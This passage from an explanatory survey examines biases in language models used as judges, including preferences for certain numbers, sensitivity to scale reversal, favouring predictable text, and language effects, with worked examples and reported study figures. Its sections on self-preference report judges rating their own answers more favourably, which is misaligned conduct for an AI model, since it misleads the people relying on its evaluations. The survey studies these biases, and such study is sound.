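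$$\frac{1(0.40) + 2(0.80) + 3(0.86) + 4(1.13) + 5(1.50)}{0.40+0.80+0.86+1.13+1.50} \approx 3.54.$$

When the judge picks at random, it rarely chooses 1, 2 or 5, so the correction raises the probability of all three. A 5 becomes more likely than a 4, but the combined probability of a 1 or a 2 also grows, from 0.10 to about 0.26, which lowers the expected score. A teacher would think the essay had been undermarked if they looked at the printed digit, but overmarked if they looked at the expected score.

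The result also depends on the strength of the correction. A score of 5 becomes more likely than a 4 only when $\lambda$ is above 0.79. At half strength, the most likely score is still 4 and the expected score is 3.60.

Essay B's modal score also rises from 4 to 5, so the two printed scores still tie. Its expected score rises from 4.09 to 4.30, and its lead over the other essay in expected score widens from 0.46 to 0.76.

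### Is a random number like a mark?

The correction depends on the assumption that a model's favourite random numbers are also its favourite marks. Research on random numbers gives reasons to doubt this. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 10 and got a 7 in 97% of the calls. For numbers from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model moved to 37 for 52% of its answers instead of spreading its choices more evenly.

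People asked to name a random number also choose 7 too often. West and Potts (2025) mention this habit in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, where they report the same excess of 7s in models after post-training. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) likewise treats models' choices as a reflection of human ones, and notes that people choose multiples of ten least, perhaps because these numbers don't feel random.

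Marks show nearly the reverse of the pattern in the random-number studies. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three model judges score 15,406 chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Between 75% and 99.6% of each judge's marks were multiples of five. The comparison is indirect because the random-number studies used different models. Still, it suggests that asking for a random number brings out habits about randomness, which has little to do with how people or models mark. Asato and colleagues put the marking instructions before the request, which may reduce this problem, but their result on answer quality shows that it doesn't remove it.

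Applying the correction at full strength would also be dangerous if a judge strongly favoured one number when picking at random. If a judge chose 7 in 97% of its random picks and spread the rest evenly over the other nine numbers, the correction would divide the odds of a 7 against any other mark by about 290, so work that deserved a 7 would almost never get one.

### Reversing the scale

A second test changes what the numbers mean and leaves the judge's probabilities alone. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Chanwoo Kim, Doyun Kim and colleagues (2026) gave judges a normal rubric, in which 5 means excellent, and a reversed one, in which 1 means excellent. The descriptions of good and bad work stayed the same. The researchers converted each reversed score $s$ back to the normal scale as $6 - s$, or $11 - s$ where the scale ran from 1 to 10. A judge that follows the descriptions should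 give an excellent summary a 5 on the normal scale and a 1 on the reversed one, which converts back to 5.

Some mismatches would occur even without reversal. Even with greedy decoding, the judges disagreed with themselves when they marked the same work twice. A likely reason is that tiny rounding differences in the computation can tip a close choice between two words in the judge's written reasoning, after which the text and the score can diverge. The researchers therefore ran the normal rubric twice and subtracted:

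$$\text{deficit} = \text{agreement between two normal runs} - \text{agreement between a normal and a reversed run}.$$

Agreement here means the share of items that got exactly the same score. These results for three of the judges on SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries with human ratings, show why the subtraction matters.

| Judge | Two normal runs | Normal and reversed | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
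| Gemma-4-31B | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

Gemma-4-31B almost always repeats its own marks on the normal scale, so its disagreements under reversal are mostly due to the reversal. Most of gpt-5.4's disagreement would have occurred without the reversal, although the two models look equally good in the middle column. Gemma ranks second of the seven judges on this test by raw agreement, but sixth by deficit.

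The researchers tested seven judges on five benchmarks (standard sets of test items), for 35 cases in total. They took 0.02 as the smallest deficit of practical interest, and 30 cases exceeded it. In 25 of those, the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero. Qwen3.5 with 122 billion weights had a bigger deficit than the 27-billion version on four of the five benchmarks, so the larger model did no better in this comparison. Of the five cases below the threshold, three were on JudgeBench, where the judge decides whether an answer is correct.

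A preference for certain numbers tends to affect a mark less when the work gives clear evidence for that mark. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on factual consistency, which a judge can check against the source article, and their largest on coherence or relevance. Doyun Kim and colleagues saw something similar when they changed the scale. Scores moved by more than 10 points out of 100 in 19.9% of cases on tasks that call for judgment, and in 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers. But gpt-5.4 had its largest SummEval deficit on consistency, and safety was among the most affected categories on another benchmark even though its criteria are fairly explicit.

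A deficit can have causes other than a preference for certain digits. A judge may revert to a strong habit of treating higher numbers as better halfway through a reversed rubric, or it may score less consistently when the rubric is unusual. The researchers tested gpt-4o-mini for this inconsistency by running the reversed rubric twice, as they had the normal one, on part of SummEval. The two reversed runs agreed on 86.6% of items, compared with 90.2% for the two normal runs and 65.0% between normal and reversed runs. Extra inconsistency therefore explains only a small part of this judge's deficit.

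### Does averaging the two directions help?

Chanwoo Kim and colleagues also tried marking each item once in each direction and averaging the two scores after conversion. On the two benchmarks with human ratings, the average agreed better with those ratings than a single normal run did in 13 of 14 cases. On the three where the judge has to identify the better answer, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 cases.

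But averaging any two runs reduces random error, and it allows half-points, which break ties. So the researchers compared the mixed average with the average of two normal runs and the average of two reversed runs, for four judges on all five benchmarks. The mixed average was not clearly better than both in any of the 20 cases. With Gemma on RewardBench, a test of which answer people would prefer, the mixed average beat two normal runs by 2.84 percentage points but two reversed runs by only 0.19. Most of the 2.84-point gain seems to come from the reversed rubric, which happened to suit this judge on this test. With the same judge on SummEval, the mixed average did slightly worse than two normal runs.

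Averaging the two directions cancels a bias completely only if the bias is equally large in both and has opposite signs after conversion, which is not guaranteed. Averaging means a user doesn't have to rely on one arbitrary direction, but it requires a second run. It is at best slightly better than marking twice in the same direction.

### Letters, Roman numerals and the order of the rubric

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) replaced the scores 1 to 5 with the letters E to A or the Roman numerals i to v. In other runs they kept the digits but listed the rubric from 5 down to 1 or in random order. Five judges marked four sets of chatbot answers under each condition.

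Compared with the ordinary prompt, using letters changed 18% to 37% of the scores, depending on the judge and the set. Roman numerals changed 16% to 52%, and listing the rubric from 5 down to 1 changed 20% to 46%. GPT-4o was usually among the steadier judges, and the small Qwen3-8B was often the least steady. These figures are upper limits on the effect of the labels, because Li and colleagues did not subtract the changes that would come from running the same prompt again. Chanwoo Kim and colleagues' results suggest that, for some judges, those changes could make up a large share of the total.

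Many scores can change without the marking getting worse. With the descending rubric, the largest share of scores to change was 46%, for Qwen3-8B on a set of 2,780 answers with human marks. Most of those scores changed by a single point, and the model's rank correlation with the human marks went from 0.51 to 0.52. Across the judges, some label changes raised the correlation with the reference marks and others lowered it, usually by a few hundredths. A random rubric order was more often harmful.

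Li and colleagues recommend trying unusual but orderly formats, such as a descending rubric or letter grades. Their results support testing each format with the judge that will use it. Roman numerals, for instance, usually helped GPT-4o slightly but usually hurt Qwen3-8B.

### What a fixed preference can do to a ranking

How can so many scores change while the order hardly does? A simple model of number preference gives an answer. Let $\theta(x)$ be how strongly a piece of work $x$ pushes the judge towards high scores, and let $b(y)$ be a preference for the score $y$ that is the same for all work. The probability of each score is then

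$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{b(y) + \theta(x)y}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_y e^{b(y)+\theta y}.$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Differentiating $Z$ brings down a factor of $y$ in each term, so the expected score is $E[y] = Z'/Z$. Differentiating again gives

$$\frac{dE[y]}{d\theta} = \frac{Z''}{Z} - \left(\frac{Z'}{Z}\right)^2 = E[y^2] - E[y]^2 = \operatorname{Var}(y).$$

A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if one score has all the probability. The expected score therefore always rises with $\theta$, whatever the preference $b$ is. A strong preference for 4s would shift every expected score towards 4, and might leave the scores close together, but a stronger essay, with a higher $\theta$, would still have a higher expected score than a weaker one.

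The printed score can't reverse the order of two essays either, though it can tie them, if the judge prints its most probable score. As $\theta$ rises, higher scores become more probable relative to lower ones, so the printed score can only stay the same or go up. A 4 is more probable than a 3 when $\theta$ is above $b(3)-b(4)$, and more probable than a 5 when $\theta$ is below $b(4)-b(5)$. Doubling the judge's weight on 4 adds about 0.7 to $b(4)$, which lowers the first limit and raises the second by that amount. Every essay with $\theta$ between the new limits gets a 4.

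Ties of this kind are common. On the scale from 0 to 100, the three judges in Gondara and colleagues' study used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores. Two randomly chosen answers got the same score 10% to 14% of the time, as would happen with seven to ten equally common scores. Each prompt had about four answers, and for 40% to 47% of prompts at least two of them shared the top score. On those prompts, a program that had to choose the best answer would have had to pick at random from the tied ones. These scores were greedily decoded, and expected scores would break many of the ties.

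The model also explains how a judge can do badly under scale reversal without changing the order. Take two essays with $\theta$ values of 0.5 and 1, and let the judge's preference be the random-number distribution from the example above, so that $b(y) = \log P_{\text{random}}(y)$. On the reversed scale the work pushes towards low numbers while the preference stays with the same digits. The results, after conversion back to the normal scale, are:

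| | Printed, normal | Expected, normal | Printed, reversed | Expected, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker essay | 4 | 3.81 | 3 | 3.13 |
| Stronger essay | 4 | 4.13 | 5 | 3.73 |

Neither essay gets an equivalent printed score when the scale is reversed, so exact agreement is zero. But the stronger essay has the higher expected score in both directions. The two essays' printed scores tie on the normal scale and differ only on the reversed one.

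Chanwoo Kim and colleagues reported similar figures for whole systems. They ranked the AI systems that had written the answers by average score, and checked whether reversing the scale changed the ranking more than repeating the scoring did. Outside SummEval, the extra change was zero in 21 of 28 cases, and on SummEval it was small for every judge. There were some bad exceptions, such as a benchmark with four systems that gpt-4o-mini ranked quite differently in the two directions. Averages over many answers also hide changes in the order of individual answers, so these results only partly support a fixed preference.

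### When the model fails

Dividing one essay's probabilities by another's tests the formula for that pair. If the judge has a fixed preference, $b$ cancels out and the ratio changes by the same factor with each step up the scale. For essays B and A the ratios are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2.33, so this pair doesn't fit the formula. The conclusion about their order still holds, because it depends only on the ratio never falling as the score rises. A fixed preference multiplies both essays' probabilities for a score by the same weight, so the ratio still never falls, and the essay whose relative probability rises with the score keeps the higher average.

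The conclusion can fail when the ratio goes up and down. Suppose a judge gives a daring essay a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 2, and a safe essay equal chances of a 3 and a 4. Their expected scores are 3.8 and 3.5. If a bias against 5s then halves their weight, the daring essay's expected score falls to 3.29 while the safe essay's stays at 3.5. The same bias applies to both essays, but it reverses their ranking. This can happen when the judge splits its probability for one essay between distant scores.

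An experiment by Asato and colleagues shows that real judges do not follow the formula. The researchers ranked work by expected score, and their correction makes a fixed change to each score's logit. If the judges had followed the formula, this correction could not have altered any ranking, so the rank correlations would have stayed the same. Mistral's correlations changed by less than a point on every task, but Llama's rose by almost 40 points on sentence similarity.

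A judge may also favour a number more for some essays than for others. If it favours 4 more strongly for long essays than for short ones, a weak long essay can score higher than a better short one. The prompt can also make a judge favour a number. When Li and colleagues added a sample answer with a score between 1 and 4, some judges tended to give that score to the answers they were marking. The ranking is unaffected if every essay comes with the same sample, but scores from different prompts are no longer comparable. And like a harsh marker, a judge with a fixed preference can rank essays correctly and still fail one that should pass.

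### Are common numbers in the training text to blame?

A judge that performs worse when the scale is reversed is sensitive to the numbers on the scale, but this doesn't show that those numbers are likelier because they were more frequent in pretraining. Reversing the scale also breaks the convention that higher means better, which the judge could have learned after pretraining, from instructions or human preferences.

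*Benford's Curse* (2025) looks more directly at digit frequencies. Numbers in real data begin with a 1 far more often than with a 9, a pattern called Benford's law. The study gave six open models seven kinds of numerical problem in which every digit was equally common in the correct answers. Mistral-7B still produced too many small digits, as one would expect if it had learned the digit frequencies in its training text.

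The judges in these studies often favoured 4s and 5s on a five-point scale and 8s on a scale from 0 to 9. Low digits are more common in text, so the overall frequency of digits can't be the main explanation. The frequency of particular marks might be, because a model could have learned from online reviews and graded work that ratings are usually high. That would still be an effect of pretraining, but it would depend on the context rather than on how common the digit is in general.

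Li and colleagues' change of labels is also evidence against a simple preference for common digits. In ordinary text "iv" is much rarer than "4", so if judges favoured 4 only because the token is common, switching to Roman numerals should have changed the spread of their marks a great deal. But for most judges the overall spread stayed roughly the same, although many individual scores moved. Part of the preference therefore seems to be for a level of praise, whatever symbol stands for it. To find out how much of the preference comes from pretraining, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on texts that differ only in how often each mark appears, then have them mark the same essays.

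## Do models give higher marks to text they find predictable?

A fixed preference for certain numbers affects every essay in the same way, so it usually doesn't change their ranking. A preference for predictable text could change the ranking, because the judge could place a weak essay in familiar wording above a better one in unusual wording. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood bias* in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*. Compared with human markers, a judge with this bias overrates text to which a language model assigns high probability and underrates text to which it assigns low probability.

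### Likelihood and perplexity

The *likelihood* of a text is the probability that a model assigns to all of its tokens in order. Software runs the model over the finished text, reads off the probability of each token given the ones before it, and multiplies these probabilities together. The result is tiny for anything longer than a few words, so researchers usually work with its logarithm. *Perplexity* also corrects for length, by averaging over the $T$ tokens of the text:

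$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\log p(t_j \mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 6 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among six equally likely tokens. Predictable text has low perplexity. In these two made-up examples, each word counts as one token.

| Sentence | Probability of each token | Likelihood | Log-likelihood | Perplexity |
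|---|---|---|---|---|
| The results were surprising | 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.001 | −6.9 | 5.6 |
| Surprising were the results | 0.01, 0.02, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.00001 | −11.5 | 17.8 |

The two sentences mean the same thing, but the second has a hundredth of the likelihood and about three times the perplexity. If a text doubles in length and its tokens stay as predictable on average, its perplexity stays the same but its log-likelihood becomes twice as negative. In a study that uses log-likelihood, long texts therefore count as improbable.

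The simple model of a judge from the discussion of number preference shows how the order can change. There, $\theta(x)$ was how strongly a piece of work pushes the judge towards high scores. Suppose it now has two parts,

$$\theta(x) = q(x) + c\,\ell(x),$$

where $q$ comes from the quality of the work and $\ell$ is the average log-probability of its tokens. The expected score always rises with $\theta$, so the judge ranks essays by this sum. If two essays differ in predictability as much as the two sentences do, their values of $\ell$ differ by 1.15. With $c = 0.5$, the more predictable essay gets a bonus of 0.58 and overtakes any essay whose lead in quality is smaller than that. A correction for favourite numbers can't remove the bonus, because it makes the same adjustment for every essay.

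### Comparing a judge's errors with likelihood

Ohi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Llama2-13B as judges on two sets of text that people had already marked. The first set had 2,846 English descriptions of structured data, marked for text structure, relevance, fluency, correctness and coverage of the data. The second had 4,221 corrections of ungrammatical sentences, marked for grammar and fluency.

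For each text, they calculated a likelihood score, the log-likelihood of the text given the task and the input. They then prompted the judge with eight randomly chosen marked examples and took its expected score. They rescaled the judge's marks and the human marks to the same mean and range, then subtracted the human mark from the judge's, so a positive difference means the judge marked the text too high. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the likelihood scores and these differences.

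Five invented texts show how this works:

| Text | Log-likelihood | Human mark | Judge's mark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | 3 | 3.9 | +0.9 |
| B | −25 | 4 | 4.1 | +0.1 |
| C | −30 | 4 | 4.4 | +0.4 |
| D | −35 | 5 | 4.2 | −0.8 |
| E | −40 | 3 | 2.4 | −0.6 |

The texts rank A, B, C, D, E by likelihood and A, C, B, E, D by difference. The rank correlation is 0.8, which shows a strong bias towards likely text. The judge also ranks C above D, although the human marker thought D was the best of the five.

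The real correlations were weaker, but all of them were positive:

| Texts and criterion | GPT-3.5 | Llama2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Data descriptions, overall | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Relevance | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Data coverage | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Text structure | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Fluency | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Grammar correction, overall | 0.43 | 0.21 |

On the data descriptions, the bias was stronger for relevance and coverage, which depend on the source data, than for text structure and fluency, which depend only on the wording. Ohi and colleagues think this is because likelihood is also a property of the wording. People give higher marks for fluency to text that reads naturally, so a judge that does the same is not making much of an error, but natural wording is no reason to think a description covers all the data.

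A judge that is merely inaccurate would not produce these results. With $m$ for the judge's mark, $h$ for the human mark and $\ell$ for the likelihood score,

$$\operatorname{cov}(m-h,\ \ell) = \operatorname{cov}(m,\ell) - \operatorname{cov}(h,\ell).$$

The first term on the right is zero for a judge that marks at random, so the result is negative if people tend to give likely texts higher marks. A positive result means that the judge's marks rise with likelihood more steeply than the human marks do, but the cause may still be something that correlates with likelihood, such as polished grammar. Rank correlations follow this equation only roughly.

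The measurement has two problems. OpenAI did not provide likelihoods for GPT-3.5, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama2-13B's instead. The higher figures in the table show that GPT-3.5 overrated text to which a different model assigned a high likelihood. Ohi and colleagues also used log-likelihood rather than perplexity, so part of the effect could be a tendency to undermark long texts. This matters for data coverage because a complete description is usually longer.

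To reduce the bias, they added eight training examples to the judge's prompt, along with the human marks. They chose examples in which the judge had greatly overrated a likely text or underrated an unlikely one. On the data descriptions, Llama2-13B's overall bias fell from 0.17 to 0.02, and its rank correlation with human marks rose from 0.40 to 0.46. GPT-3.5's bias fell only from 0.38 to 0.32, while its agreement with human marks rose from 0.48 to 0.58. The reductions on grammar correction were small. GPT-3.5's bias on fluency rose slightly, from 0.26 to 0.29, although its fluency marks agreed much better with the human ones.

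### GPT-4 and familiar news

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found a similar pattern in a stronger judge. They grouped the news summaries in SummEval by the rating each one had received, from GPT-4 or from human experts, and calculated the average perplexity of each group with an older OpenAI model. They did the same for the articles that the summaries were based on. These are the averages for coherence:

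| Rating | Summaries, GPT-4's ratings | Summaries, experts' ratings | Articles, GPT-4's ratings | Articles, experts' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

The experts also gave slightly higher ratings to more predictable summaries. But from a rating of 2 to a rating of 5, perplexity falls by 2.81 when GPT-4 does the rating and by only 0.44 when the experts do.

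The columns for the articles are stronger evidence, because GPT-4 gave higher ratings to summaries of predictable articles and the experts did not. If predictable articles were just easier to summarise well, the experts should have rated those summaries higher too. But summaries often reuse the article's wording, so this result may only reflect the same preference for predictable summaries.

In the same study, GPT-4's marks for different criteria were also closely correlated when it gave them in one response. The correlation between its marks for coherence and consistency was 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human marks. Stureborg and colleagues call this *anchoring*. The first mark is already part of the text when the model produces the second, so familiar wording that raises the mark for coherence could also raise the mark for factual consistency. A test with GPT-3.5 suggests the order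 matters. The model's marks for coherence agreed best with the experts' when coherence was the first of the four criteria, and less well when it was third or fourth.

The judges' ratings were also skewed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly gave marks between 70 and 100 on a scale from 1 to 100, with peaks at 90 and 95, which is another case of number preference.

### When predictability is a sign of quality

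Clear and correct prose is often predictable, which makes all of these results harder to interpret. For example, a missing verb makes a sentence both worse and less probable. A judge could therefore give predictable text higher marks because it is better written.

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, tested how well perplexity alone measures text quality. They used eight sets of texts with human marks on 34 criteria, and compared each text's human mark with the score a model gave when prompted and, where they could calculate it, with the model's perplexity. On criteria about how the text is written, low perplexity correlated with human marks at 0.51 on average, while the prompted scores reached 0.44. For fluency alone, the correlations were 0.43 for perplexity and about 0.31 for each of the three prompts.

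Perplexity matched human marks poorly on other criteria, such as groundedness (whether a reply in a conversation uses the information supplied). Llama 3 70B's perplexity had a correlation of only 0.08 with the human marks for groundedness, compared with about 0.30 for its prompted scores. For two smaller models, perplexity was almost unrelated to groundedness.

These results fit Ohi and colleagues' finding that the bias is strongest on criteria that depend on the source. Perplexity is useful evidence about fluency, so a judge may be right to give it some weight when scoring fluency. Giving it any weight when scoring groundedness is an error, because it is nearly useless as evidence of that.

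In models of other media, likelihood can be a very poor measure of quality. Li, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Noise Lowers the Loss*, replaced stretches of music with white noise. When these stretches were long, music-generating models assigned the damaged recordings a higher likelihood than the originals, because noise is regular and easy to predict once it has started.

### Do models favour their own answers because they are predictable?

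Model judges often prefer their own answers, a tendency known as *self-preference*. A model's own output is usually predictable to it, so self-preference might be a form of likelihood bias.

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) measured self-preference using pairs of chatbot answers that people had compared. GPT-4's verdict as a judge matched people's 94.5% of the time when they preferred GPT-4's answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. The paper's measure of self-preference is the difference between these rates, 0.52.

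To look for a cause of self-preference, the researchers sorted pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and compared how often the judge and the people chose the first answer. Of the six open models that had written answers in the dataset, four preferred low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. Their preference was about the same whether or not one of the answers was their own, as we would expect if predictability explained self-preference. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also preferred low-perplexity answers more than people did. The researchers could not test GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference, because they could not get its perplexities.

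The figure of 0.52 may also overstate GPT-4's bias. People preferred its answer in 88% of the pairs behind the figure. In the other 12%, the choice may often have been close or a matter of taste, and even an unbiased judge would disagree with people more often on such pairs. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes a related criticism of four well-known studies of self-preference. It compares a judge's preference for its own answer with its preference for another model's answer in matched cases. On average, the judge's uncertainty about which answer was better accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Half of the results lost statistical significance, but some self-preference remained.

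Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested the perplexity explanation on newer judges. Each judge decided whether an answer met a specific requirement. The researchers took the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own answers that failed the requirement, and divided it by the same rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For nine open models, they then compared only answers with similar perplexity. If predictability fully explained self-preference, the ratio should have been about 1.

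Among the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 0.94 for following simple instructions, 1.03 for medical advice and 1.48 for computer programs (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61). The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own answers for a useful comparison. Because a quarter of all answers is a broad group, the judge's own answers may still have been more predictable than the others in the lowest-perplexity quarter.

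Whether a judge recognised its own work was a better guide. On programs, the ratio was 1.88 when a judge identified an answer as its own and 0.72 when it failed to identify its own answer. A model may recognise its text partly because the text is predictable to it, so the two explanations could overlap. GPT-5 had by far the largest ratio on programs, about 20, but it was not among the nine models in this analysis, just as GPT-4 was missing from the earlier one.

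Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording by having ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose sets of 20 story ideas from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then rated all the sets from 1 to 7. Two of them gave nearly everything the same few marks. For the other eight, self-preference in the overall mark was almost exactly zero after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's choices and how harshly each judge marked.

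That result would be expected if self-preference came from familiar wording, but also if earlier studies had mistaken better answers for bias, and Chae and colleagues did not measure perplexity. In a second experiment, they told the judge who had chosen each set, sometimes falsely. Sets labelled "your own selection" scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on average than sets labelled "another language model", regardless of who had really chosen them. Some favouritism therefore does not depend on how predictable the work is.

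### The same answer in another language

Translation changes how predictable an answer is without changing its meaning. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) used professional translations of the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Hindi and Hebrew received some of the highest marks, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. The range was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, and GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern. If judges simply rewarded predictable text, the highest marks should have gone to languages that are common in training data.

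Answers that were less predictable to the models tended to get higher marks. Zhou, Resck and colleagues suggest that a model has a less definite standard for good text in a language it handles less well, and so marks more generously. But the language still made a difference to the marks after they controlled for predictability. Within a single language, the link between predictability and marks varied with the subject and the model, so we can infer little from the overall pattern about how a model would mark two English essays.

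The judges still distinguished good answers from bad ones within each language, often in more than 90% of pairs. But when the researchers applied one pass mark to every language, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages.

Judges that compare two answers directly can behave differently. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) tested judges on pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, with one in English and the other in another language. When the question was in English, the judges usually favoured the English answer. One judge's preferences correlated at only −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in perplexity. Part of that correlation may arise because a model that has learned the right answer usually assigns it a higher probability. Language also had an effect that perplexity did not explain, especially for low-resource languages such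 as Yoruba.

Newer studies have retested the effect of language and whether judges prefer their own text because it has low perplexity for them, with mixed results. Ohi and colleagues' main test compares a text's likelihood with the gap between a judge's marks and human marks. None of the newer studies repeats this test on a judge from 2025 or 2026. It is hard for outsiders to run on the leading commercial models because it needs the probability of every token in the text being marked.

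### Rewriting an essay without changing its argument

Comparing a model's scores with those of human markers accounts only for the credit that people also give to predictable prose. It can't show whether the model responds to predictability itself or to something related, such as a formal tone. A better test is to rewrite an essay to make it more or less predictable and see whether the model's score changes, provided that the quality stays the same.

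Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 short essays in standard academic English and made three new versions of each. One had grammar and spelling mistakes, one was informal, and one imitated the phrasing of a non-native speaker. The content was meant to stay the same. They told two models to mark the content from 1 to 10 and not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English. The average loss of marks was:

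| Version | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six losses were statistically significant. The same changes made little difference to answers in mathematics and programming, where the judge could check whether the solution was right.

Wording clearly affected the essay marks, but Jadhav and colleagues did not measure likelihood, so the study does not show that predictability was the reason. Spelling and grammar mistakes usually make text much harder to predict, yet they lowered marks the least, while informal writing lowered them the most. That looks more like a preference for formal style than for predictable text. The experiment was also small, and the human marks applied to each question rather than to each version, so nobody confirmed that the informal essays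 were just as persuasive.

*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) reports a more robust system, built to score the content of answers. Spelling mistakes had no noticeable effect on its scores until more than 30% of the characters were wrong. Repeating text generally lowered the scores, which is hard to explain as a simple reward for predictability because language models can easily predict a repeated passage.

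To isolate the effect of predictability, a rewriting experiment would need expert marks for every version and each version's perplexity under the model doing the judging. The wording would also have to vary enough that formal style and predictability did not always go together.

### Second-language writing, dialect and original work

There is little evidence about particular groups of writers. Jadhav and colleagues' "non-native" essays were imitations, and real learners do not all make the same mistakes. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes an earlier study by Liu, Qi and Lu of real writers with four first languages. In that study, a GPT model fine-tuned to score essays was more lenient than human raters, most of all with German speakers. A writer's first language can therefore affect how much a model's marks differ from human ones, but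 this comparison does not show whether predictability is the cause.

None of the experiments above tested how judges mark essays in regional or ethnic dialects of English, which have their own grammar and differ from informal English full of slang.

These studies did not isolate originality either. Perplexity measures how unexpected the words are, which is only loosely related to how new the ideas are, since a writer can make a new argument in predictable sentences or express a cliché in strange ones. To find out whether judges undervalue original work, researchers would need essays that experts rate equally highly but whose ideas differ in originality.

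## Do later training and written reasoning remove these effects?

Arguments against AI marks usually focus on pretraining. But models that mark essays have had further training, and many now write an analysis before they give a score. Either change could weaken or strengthen a judge's number preference and likelihood bias.

### What preference training does to the probabilities

In preference training, every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gets a reward $r(x,y)$, a number that is higher for responses people like better. The training algorithm adjusts the model to raise the average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the old model:

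$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y\mid x)\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. To find the best $p$, define

$$p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r$ and substituting it into the first equation gives

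$$J(p) = \beta\log Z - \beta\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The last sum is never negative and is zero only when $p = p_{\text{new}}$, so $p_{\text{new}}$ is the best possible result of training. Real training only approximates it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) and the thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

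After preference training, a model still produces a distribution over tokens, but that distribution no longer estimates how text usually continues. The critics' argument assumed that training has no separate term for quality. Preference training adds a term for what people like, although those people were mostly comparing chatbot answers rather than marks. The defenders' proof does not cover a model trained this way.

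The formula still multiplies by the old model's probabilities. If the old model made one score ten times as likely as another, training makes the second more likely than the first only when its reward is higher by more than $\beta\log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$.

A reward can also create a number preference. In the earlier example, the judge gives essay A a 4 with probability 0.45. Suppose a 4 earns one unit more reward than any other score. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of a 4 rises to 0.69, and with a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.25$, it rises to 0.98. If a 4 earns the extra unit on every essay, training only strengthens a fixed preference, but under the same formula, giving the extra reward to whichever mark suits the essay makes the marks more accurate.

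### Scores before and after post-training

Sato and colleagues compared four small open models (Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B) with their post-trained versions. The models rated the quality of translations in seven language pairs, the quality of grammar corrections in English and Japanese, and the difficulty of words in nine languages. The researchers prompted them for a score from 0 to 9 with no explanation. They sampled ten answers from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged the valid ones.

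They measured clustering by *kurtosis*. For scores with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\text{average of }(s-\mu)^4}{\sigma^4} - 3.$$

Kurtosis is 0 for a bell curve and large when nearly all the scores sit in a narrow peak and a few lie far away. For example, if a judge gave one score to 992 of 1,000 translations and another score to the other eight, the kurtosis of its scores would be about 120. With seven outliers instead of eight, it would be about 138.

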